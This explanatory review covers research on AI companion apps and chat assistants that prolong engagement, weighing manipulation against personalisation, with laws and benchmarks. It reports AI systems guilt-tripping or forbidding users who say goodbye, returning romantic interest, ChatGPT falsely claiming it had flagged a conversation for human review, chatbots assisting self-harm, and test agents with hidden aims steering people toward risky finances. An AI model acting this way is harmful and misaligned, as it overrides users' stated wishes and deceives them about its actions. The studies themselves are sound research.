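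The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and send a scripted goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish. The average for all six apps is 31%.

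These replies are common, but the test can't show that the companies planned them. On Character.ai, for instance, users write the characters, and one described as a possessive boyfriend may refuse to let someone leave because of that description. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it had earlier experimented with choosing replies that prolong conversations.

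To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers built a companion and had 1,161 American adults talk to it. After 15 minutes they told each person to say goodbye, and the companion gave one of six replies at random. People could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, though the neutral one was plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

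| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

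The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold boost in engagement. That figure counts messages, from a baseline of less than a quarter of a message per person. If the preceding 15 minutes are included, the same reply lengthened the whole session by about 9%, which a product team would still consider a very good result for one sentence.

### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they felt after the reply. They then checked whether each reply changed a feeling, and whether that feeling was associated with staying longer. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages in all five manipulative versions, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase.

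This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment because people rated their feelings after deciding whether to stay, and those who stayed might have concluded that they must have been curious. A further experiment with 1,160 people gives better evidence. It randomly assigned them a neutral reply or the "one more thing" reply after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 with the "one more thing" reply and 51 with the neutral one, while enjoyment was about 57 with both. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after the shorter conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

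The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one, whose companion had just forbidden them to go, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include these repeated goodbyes.

A stated wish to leave is unusually direct evidence of what someone wants, and most of these replies got people to act against it for a minute or so. The experiment is weaker evidence of this because the researchers chose the moment of the goodbye, and some participants may have been happy to go on. The "one more thing" reply is harder to judge than the others, because a user would be glad to hear it if the companion had remembered that their train was about to leave. The researchers did not ask participants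 afterwards whether what they heard was worth staying for.

Three of the five replies significantly raised the intention to quit, which partly supports the argument that companies lose users by treating them badly. The most effective reply did not raise it. People rated that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they didn't hold it against the app. If real users react the same way, A/B tests would lead a company away from the crude tactics and towards the one that doesn't make users want to quit.

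### A month with a warmer or colder model

A chatbot can also keep people by acting like a friend throughout the conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this behaviour in a Llama model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. While such a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that makes replies more relationship-seeking when they add it and more distant when they subtract it:

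steered state = original state + λ × steering vector

The researchers set λ to five values from −1 to 1. At 1, the model joked, described feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Participants could not talk the model out of its manner, which they might have managed if a written instruction had produced it.

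The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of these versions. Each person talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters or British politics) and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. People rated the two kinds as equally helpful throughout. Developers usually collect graders' preferences from single exchanges, when the advantage of a warm manner is largest, so training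 on those preferences would tend to make models warmer than people will want a month later.

Remembering earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. They did notice the memory, and rated the model's recall at 84 out of 100 when it had memory and 33 when it didn't. Among the versions without memory, a relationship-seeking one seemed more personalised than a colder one, so a friendly manner can apparently give the impression that the model knows the user.

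Appeal and attachment both peaked at a λ of about 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.28, which is fairly close to the most attractive setting.

### Attachment grew, but well-being did not improve

While the appeal of the warmer versions faded, some signs of attachment grew. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. These ratings rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Ratings of how understood participants felt by the model fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with the warmer versions. By the end, people who had used a relationship-seeking version were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship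 in future.

Random assignment means that the model's manner caused these differences. How much attachment had built up is less certain, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model. A behavioural check was also ambiguous. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly on average.

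Kirk and colleagues compare these results with a pattern from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Relationship-seeking versions made it modestly more common, with roughly one additional case for every 23 people who used them. It also appeared among people who used colder versions.

People were in a slightly better mood after talking to the warmer versions, though this advantage also shrank. Over the month, the model's manner had no detectable effect on emotional health, with an estimate of 0.00 standard deviations and a margin of error of 0.05. This excludes a benefit as large as the 0.06 that people gained from leaving Facebook. For social health, which covers loneliness and contact with other people, the estimate was 0.04 (range −0.02 to 0.10), so a small benefit remains possible.

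Talking about emotions for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics, but this doesn't mean that the emotional conversations harmed them. People in a separate group, who had just one conversation and returned a month later, had about the same emotional health as those who had discussed emotions every weekday. Those who had discussed politics did a little better. The trial shows that a warm model was no better for people than a cold one. It gives weaker evidence about whether talking to either is better than talking to neither, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

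The trial also provides limited evidence about retention because it required participants to talk to the model every weekday. The researchers could measure whether people wanted to come back, but not whether they would have done so without the requirement.

### Heavy use and lower well-being

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and MIT studied people who chose how long to talk to ChatGPT. They used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, so an average over all users would barely reflect a change in how ChatGPT treated this group.

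*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes a 28-day trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT. The effects of talking to ChatGPT by voice depended on people's emotional state at the start and on how much time they spent using it. Those who spent the most time tended to end the month lonelier and more dependent. The trial can establish the effects of the assigned versions, but not whether spending more time caused these outcomes, because the researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT. Someone going through a divorce, for example, may feel lonely and also have more free evenings to spend using it.

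The same problem affects *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,131 adult users of Character.AI. People who used its chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. Among people with other main purposes, each step up in intensity was associated with a rise of 0.30 in the well-being score. Among those seeking companionship, the figure was 0.31 lower, or almost exactly zero. Because intensive use was associated with higher well-being only in the first group, a company that wanted to use it as a measure of benefit would have to know why each person was there.

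That comparison rests on only about 12% of the sample. When the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots or from their chat records, the difference between the groups was not significant. Their questions about intensity also covered more than time, including whether people felt proud of using the chatbots, and people who feel proud of a hobby probably tend to be happier anyway.

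The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, states that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show that opening up was the cause. Zhang and colleagues give two explanations: people may get into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of friends, or unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

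### Very long conversations

Some of the longest conversations come from people who lost touch with reality. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of messages between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month believing that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Brooks would have looked like one of ChatGPT's most satisfied users if judged by retention or messages per user.

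*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs from 19 such people, containing 391,562 messages. An AI model labelled each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or a claim that the chatbot was conscious. The researchers estimated how many messages would follow each one, adjusting for its position in the conversation. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the person or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot presented itself as conscious.

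Chatbots often returned users' romantic interest, and were 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within three messages of a user doing so. This might well prolong a conversation, but the logs can't show whether it did. A person who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably talk for hours whatever it replies, and erotic role-play inherently takes many messages. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations, although they write in their conclusion that such themes "promoted" extremely long conversations. Testing this would require randomly varying whether a model returns romantic interest, which would be hard to do ethically with people at risk.

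All 19 people, or their relatives, had come forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The logs therefore can't be used to estimate how often such episodes happen or how many people have affectionate conversations without harm. The labels also matched the majority of human raters only about 78% of the time in a test sample.

### The evidence that companions relieve loneliness

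Some of the evidence favours companion apps. In an earlier set of studies, De Freitas and others found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika. Of these students, 90% said they were lonely, and 90% said the chatbot gave them moderate to high social support. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether Replika made them less lonely. Moore and colleagues cite a stronger result from a randomised trial of a chatbot built for therapy, in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more than people on a waiting list.

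Longer studies are less encouraging. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. Loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that use appeared to make them lonelier later. Following the same people over time helps establish which came first, but something else, such as a worsening illness, could still have caused both. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers, which also found that more chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, and vice versa.

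These results need not conflict. A widower who talks to a companion app every evening may feel less lonely for an hour each time, but go out less than he would have without it. A survey straight after each conversation would measure only the relief. To measure the overall effect, researchers would have to give some lonely people a companion app to use as they like, give others none, and compare the two groups' friendships a year later.

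### Whether people are attached or addicted

Dolan's article is about a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They examined 12 studies of chatbots and robots and concluded that none of the evidence established attachment or addiction in the strict sense. In psychology, people are attached to someone if they want to stay close, turn to that person for comfort in distress, draw confidence from the relationship when trying new things, and suffer when separated. Addiction means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing it despite real harm. Someone can like a chatbot and use it every day without meeting either definition.

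By this standard, the sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured covers only one of the four parts of attachment. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports another study's finding that some users grieve when a company changes a companion's personality. That grief also covers only one part, but it does show that these users did not treat chatbots as interchangeable. They may keep paying for a product they enjoy less because leaving would mean losing a particular character.

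The review does not rule out that people can become addicted. It covers work only up to 2025, and its selection was not exhaustive, partly because the researchers lost the records of their original search. Others read the evidence differently. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, describe addiction to role-play, companions, and endless questions and answers. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that heavy chatbot use can fit psychiatrists' framework for behavioural addictions.

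Part of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires, many of which researchers adapted from scales for social media or smartphone addiction. The scoping review warns that some may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance. A programmer who can't finish the day's work when an assistant is down might score as dependent without being emotionally attached to it. Frequency of use isn't enough to identify dependence either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment or a central role in coping with distress. A company could learn more by asking people whether they have tried to cut down and failed.

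### Companion-chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, its operator must make clear that it isn't. Operators also need a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and they must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and from July 2027 operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

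The logs that Moore and colleagues studied show why legislators wanted such procedures. People expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in just over half of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

SB 243 does much less about engagement. An early version would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and against chatbots encouraging more use, but legislators removed this. As passed, the law doesn't stop an app from begging an adult not to leave. A reminder every three hours would come far too late to affect the farewell replies, which worked after five minutes. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has similar gaps. It requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and a regular reminder, for adults as well as children, that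 the companion is not human.

Washington State's HB 2225 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars operators from using manipulative techniques to prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as having the chatbot simulate loneliness or guilt when the minor wants to end the conversation. That would cover the reply in which the companion says it exists only for the user. The more effective "one more thing" reply expresses no distress, so the provision might not cover it.

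The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative techniques since February 2025, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An extra 80 seconds of conversation would hardly qualify by itself. The proposed Digital Fairness Act may fit these replies better, because a regulator could ask whether a reply had distorted someone's choice to leave without proving that the person was attached or addicted to the chatbot.

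## Tests for telling personalisation from manipulation in chat assistants

To decide whether a chatbot's reply distorted someone's choice, a regulator needs a definition of manipulation and a way to detect it. Reading the reply may not be enough, because the same words can be used to teach someone well or to keep them typing.

Suppose a student, Noor, tells her chat assistant that she has a statistics exam in three weeks. The assistant stores the date, matches her joking tone and ends each reply with an offer such as "Want to try another one?" She could be using either of two versions: a "marks version", which developers trained to raise students' exam marks, or a "use version", which they trained to raise students' message counts and active days. In the first week both versions write the same replies, because Noor has a lot to learn and practice raises both her mark and her message count.

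In the second week the versions diverge. One night Noor gets nine out of ten probability questions right and says she is tired. The marks version tells her that she knows the topic and suggests sleep. The use version, which has stored her remark about panicking in exams, offers to go over "the part most people get wrong". She stays another forty minutes and is tired the next day.

Any test that uses only the first week's transcript must give the same result for both versions. To tell them apart that early, an observer needs other information, such as how the developers chose the replies, what Noor understands about that choice, or how she would have done without the offers. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters.

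### Four accounts applied to the exam assistant

The most influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities" (quoted in Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*). To apply this definition, an observer would need to know whether Noor understands why she gets the offers and whether they target a weakness. In the second week, the use version clearly meets the definition if someone intended the effect, because it plays on her fear of panicking without telling her.

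Secrecy alone doesn't separate the versions, though, because Noor doesn't know what either was trained to do. Most users know equally little about any assistant. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on defining AI manipulation for the law, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. A covertness test can miss open pressure, such as a companion that forbids its user to leave, and can wrongly flag harmless teaching, such as a tutor quietly giving a nervous student an easy question first.

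Robert Noggle, another philosopher, defines manipulation as trying to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of what the manipulator thinks that person ought to have. The use version keeps Noor more worried than her results justify. An observer could check this by comparing her confidence with her practice scores. If she gets 90% of the questions right but thinks she has only an even chance of passing, she is too worried.

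However, the same gap could come from an honest mistake or from Noor's temperament. Someone also has to decide how worried a student should be two weeks before an exam. Software has no view about what Noor ought to feel, so applying Noggle's account means substituting the developer's view or Noor's. The account may also miss influence that works through habit, because Noor could know that she is ready and tap "yes" anyway without having any false beliefs.

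Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* that manipulators choose a method of influence because it works and are indifferent to whether it shows people the reasons they have. On this account, the use version can count as manipulative from the first day, since its developers would have kept the offers whether or not Noor had a reason to continue. To apply the account, an observer would need the training objective and the records of how the company chose between versions.

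The marks version can also count as manipulative under Klenk's account, though less obviously. If its developers rewarded only higher marks, training would also have favoured a false warning that scared students into revising. They cared about the result, but they too were indifferent to whether students got there through good reasons. Accurate and useful replies can therefore count as manipulative because of how they were selected. A sincere developer whose assistant misleads people by accident can also escape the charge of manipulation.

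Carroll and colleagues describe four criteria that a definition of manipulation might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but they don't choose between such definitions. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Both versions have this incentive, because the use version's reward depends on what Noor does next and the marks version can raise her mark only by changing what she does. An incentive also doesn't show that the system has learned to act on it.

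They use "intent" to mean that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that they make no claim about whether software has a mind, and that designers remain responsible. They also cite a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects, which suggests one way to test for intent. Developers could retrain the use version with simulated students who leave sooner when they get an offer. If the offers disappear, the system was probably making them because of their effect on use. If they remain, it may have copied a habit from human tutors. Outsiders can't run this test without access to the training.

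Covertness is hard to measure by asking Noor, because a question such as "Did you notice the assistant trying to keep you here?" leads her towards saying yes. Harm is usually measured against what would have happened otherwise, which is also difficult because someone has to choose the alternative, and Noor might have revised with a friend, used a rival assistant or watched videos. Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be harmful at all, because a paternalistic default can meet the other three criteria and leave the person better off.

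### When the assistant changes what Noor wants

Harm is even harder to judge if the conversations change Noor's preferences. Suppose she at first prefers to revise alone, but after an evening with the assistant she wants its company. Beforehand, she tells a researcher that she doesn't want a month of such evenings, but at the end of the month she says she is glad she had them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed function scores everything the AI does. In the paper's model, the score is *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the value that a person in mental state θ puts on an action *a* that turns situation *s* into *s*′. The state θ includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and the AI's actions can change it. The same person can therefore score the same action and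 result differently in different mental states, and a developer has to choose which state to use for scoring.

In a version with invented numbers, Noor scores an evening session at −10 with her original preferences and at +10 with her changed ones. She scores an evening without a session at 0 either way. One session changes her preferences, and one evening off changes them back. The table covers five evenings and applies each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

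| Objective | Preferences used for scoring | Score for five sessions | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Those she has at the start of each evening | −10 + 40 = 30 | A session every evening |
| Final | Those she has at the end | 50 | A session every evening |
| Initial | Those she had at the start | −50 | No sessions |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | −50 | No sessions |
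| Constrained real-time | Her current ones, but the assistant may not change them | Not allowed | No sessions |
| Myopic | Her current ones, looking only one evening ahead | −10 for the first | No sessions |
| Privileged | Those that somebody has judged correct | −50 or 50 | Depends on the judgement |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those she could have, and none may be worse off | −50 and 50 | No sessions |

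With the real-time objective, changing Noor lowers the total score by 10 after the first evening, makes no difference to it after the second and raises it from the third. Carroll and colleagues give the same pattern, with scores of −100 and 100, for a system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems that maximise total engagement over time come close to the real-time objective. With the final objective, the change raises the total after a single evening, because the changed person does all the scoring.

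The objectives that lead to no sessions may not be safer, because they would also rule out good influence. The same numbers could describe a student who hates statistics and comes to love it thanks to a good tutor. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind such an example can reverse people's intuitions without changing the mathematics. The scores alone therefore can't show whether the influence was legitimate.

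A person's original preferences can also be a poor guide. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep him writing poetry while he was miserable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. They doubt that a perfect objective exists, but note that people help friends and children in acceptable ways without one.

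### Ratings once the result is known

An obvious way to improve on immediate approval is to ask Noor after the exam. People who rate advice immediately are partly rating the result they expect, and the advice can inflate that expectation. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chat models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses. Models trained on ratings given after raters saw a simulated outcome served users' needs better than models trained on immediate ratings.

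Asking Noor for a rating in July has an advantage over immediate thumbs-up ratings like those in the Claude data. By then she will know about any mistakes the exam exposed, such as the assistant telling her that a topic wouldn't come up when it did.

But Noor still can't see how she would have done without the late-night sessions. If she gets 68, she may credit them, though with more sleep she might have got 72. Late ratings also don't correct for changed preferences. They amount to the final objective from the table, because Noor gives them after she has come to want the assistant's company. They work best for outcomes the assistant can't persuade her to see differently, such as an exam mark.

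### Limits and trials without a feature

Noor could also decide each afternoon how long she wants to study with the assistant that night, much as people in the 2020 phone experiment set limits for the next day. Suppose students with the marks version plan to study for 45 minutes on average and stop at about that time, while those with the use version plan 30 minutes and stay for 70. The extra 40 minutes are probably unwanted. The timing of Noor's return visits would be less informative, because her schedule depends on the exam date whichever version she has.

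The time limits a student sets could become less informative over the weeks, because a student whom the assistant has made anxious may ask for two hours and use all of them. A company could reduce this problem by asking for a limit before the first session and again after a few days' break.

To learn what each feature does, the company can remove it for a random group of students, switching off the closing offers for one group, memory for another and tone-matching for a third. Suppose students with the offers study for ten hours and score 68 on average, and those without them study for seven hours and score 69. The offers would have raised use by 43% with no sign of better marks. The company shouldn't assume that each feature helps. In the month-long trial of warmer and colder versions, memory made no difference to how helpful people found the model.

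Such a trial would need about 3,500 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in marks, if marks have a standard deviation of 15 points. The company would also need the students' marks, which many would not report. An average effect of zero could hide a gain for students who put off revision and a loss for those who worry too much, so the company would have to compare these groups separately. Still, this is the most direct test of whether an offer helps or harms people. It doesn't show why the company made the offer, so it can't settle whether Klenk would call the offer manipulation.

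### Disclosing the tactic

If influence depends on concealment, it should weaken when people learn about it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 American adults who wanted advice on subjects such as managing money. Everyone talked to an AI agent with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them towards high-risk financial decisions. After the agent's third reply, about half saw a warning that it could be manipulative, followed by labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic. They could click to see the relevant phrase, how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve.

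People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the agent's aim without the disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. The disclosures, which labelled particular phrases and motives, had a much bigger effect than the banner about sycophancy had on people's judgement. The banner gave only a general warning.

The experiment used only a manipulative agent, so it can't show whether the labels made people better judges or just more suspicious. A mistaken label might have reduced an honest tutor's influence too. Testing this would require adding the same labels to good advice.

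At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, but people who had not seen the labels still rated the advice higher than those who had. Perhaps the labels had given more detailed reasons for doubt, or perhaps an early good impression is hard to undo. If the second explanation is right, hindsight ratings will be too high even when people know about the hidden aim.

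The labels came from the agent's own plan, because it had to choose a tactic before writing each reply. Labelling replies from the text alone was much less reliable. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, their agreement was moderate, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11. If people agree only moderately about an agent built to manipulate, they will probably agree even less about Noor's friendly study assistant.

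A company does have the equivalent of the agent's plan, since it knows what it trained and tested for. It could tell Noor "I offered another question because you missed two of the last three" or "I offered one because students who get an offer stay longer". If many students decline after reading the second explanation, the offer's success probably depended on their not knowing the reason. If they still accept, they may want the practice or may find it just as hard to stop as before.

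### Two automated benchmarks

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers have also built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts that can be given to any model, with another model grading the answers. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced *DarkBench*, which has 660 prompts covering six dark patterns: favouring the developer's brand, fostering a false friendship to retain users, sycophancy, claiming human qualities, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted summarised or reworded. They tested 14 models and found a dark pattern in 48% of cases on average, with rates for individual models from 30% to 61%. Sycophancy was the least common, at 13%. Llama 3 70B had the highest rate of false friendship, at 97% of the relevant tests.

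The DarkBench prompts were written to bring out these patterns, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users meet them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to real use in *EUDAIMONIA*. They searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for casual opening messages that led models to break rules the researchers had drawn up with advice from psychologists and safety staff. Of the 969 messages in the benchmark, 322 are original and 647 are versions rewritten by AI models to make a violation more likely. Each message is checked against one or more of nine rules, including rules against flattery, claiming emotions and "engagement hooks", for a total of 3,147 checks per model.

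| Model | Rules broken, opening messages | Rules broken, longer conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the longer conversations have two to five turns and a rule counts as broken if any reply breaks it. The highest rate on opening messages was 67.3%, for Grok-3, which came out 19 months before Grok-4.7. A company can therefore change this behaviour quickly. More reasoning before the answer did not help Claude Opus 4.6, the only model tested this way.

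The overall ranking is fairly reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 did the grading, and two judges from other companies produced almost the same order. The results for engagement hooks are much less reliable. Of the replies checked for hooks, Claude flagged 49.3% and GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3%. When the researchers reworded users' messages slightly without changing the meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, though some of those changes may have come from the models writing different replies.

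A first reply that follows the rules is also weak evidence that later replies will. Huang and colleagues continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user. When the first reply had followed a rule, a later one broke it 45.9% of the time. They say that they measure behaviour linked to risk rather than harm itself, and that one bad reply does not necessarily hurt anyone.

### Is "come back anytime" always a hook?

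The grading instructions for EUDAIMONIA list "Come back anytime" as a hook unless it is tied to a concrete task or the user has asked for a companion. They also list unusually chatty tone-matching as a violation when a neutral tone is appropriate. Noor's assistant could break both rules in the first week, whichever version she has.

It would be odd to call "come back anytime" manipulative in every context. When Noor says she is going to bed, the phrase lets her leave without giving her a reason to hurry back, and a librarian might say the same. The phrase could matter more to someone who has just said that nobody else listens to him, because it presents the assistant as always available when people are not.

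The exception for concrete tasks doesn't correspond to the effect on use either. "Do the mock paper tomorrow and we'll go through your mistakes" would pass, though it is probably much more likely to bring Noor back. It also gives her a good reason to return. A company could randomly leave out the closing phrase and see whether people return less, and whether those who return because of it are glad they did. If leaving it out changes nothing, the phrase is at worst poor style. The benchmark is more useful for finding replies to test this way than for deciding which are manipulative.

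### What restraint costs users

A cautious developer might respond by deliberately making the assistant less helpful, so that Noor does more of the work herself. Chen and Gero (2026) studied the drawbacks of this approach in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. They asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no chatbot, and with six chatbots that had deliberate obstacles. One answered only with questions, one gave a single sentence at a time, one required a prompt of at least 20 words, and one asked people to draft their own answer first. The other two hid the reply unless people held down four keys or kept restarting a 15-second timer.

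All six obstacles made the task harder and slower. People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and almost three minutes longer with the one that only asked questions. With every obstacle, they took longer on average than when they wrote alone, so someone who only wanted a finished paragraph would have been better off without the chatbot.

In return, people felt the writing was more their own. Most of the obstacles also helped them remember it. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall was 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with the one that asked questions and 0.88 when people wrote alone. Drafting an answer first did not significantly improve recall, perhaps because the chatbot then supplied a complete text people could copy.

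Whether this was worth it depended on what people wanted. One participant had already chosen an argument and needed supporting facts, so more questions got in the way. Another got round the 20-word minimum by typing repeated letters. Noor might find questions ideal while she is learning a method, but infuriating when she has forgotten a formula ten minutes before the exam. Many participants wanted to be able to switch between the two kinds of help.

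The study was small, its tasks took minutes, and it measured memory of a paragraph rather than learning. But it shows that a chatbot designed to give less help at a time can be used more. People sent an average of 6.04 messages to the chatbot that gave one sentence at a time, compared with 2.13 to the ordinary one. A product team counting messages would have seen engagement nearly triple because of a feature meant to reduce reliance on AI.

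### The developers' written standards

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standards for how their models should treat someone like Noor. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its standard, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness, the foundation, means that models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets. A person's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value.

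Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, addresses engagement more directly, telling Claude not to flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and that reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. It also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to the hidden-influence account.

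The two approaches could lead to different replies if Noor asks for ten more questions at midnight. OpenAI's gives more weight to her request, though the model might, out of care, mention that she had planned to sleep. Anthropic's gives more weight to what she would think of the extra hour on reflection. That is closer to considered preference, but Claude has to guess what she would think, and it's still unclear whether to imagine her reflecting as she was when she wanted to revise alone or as she is now, when she wants company.

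Outsiders could check some of this by opening several hundred accounts, sending each the same week of messages about an exam, and then having half say that they are tired and have finished. If the assistant keeps offering more help at the same rate in both groups, it is ignoring what users say they want. Repeating the test with accounts that mention a fear of failing could show whether the assistant makes more offers to anxious students. OpenAI has retired much of its detailed style guidance in favour of judgement, which may produce better replies but gives outsiders fewer specific rules to check.

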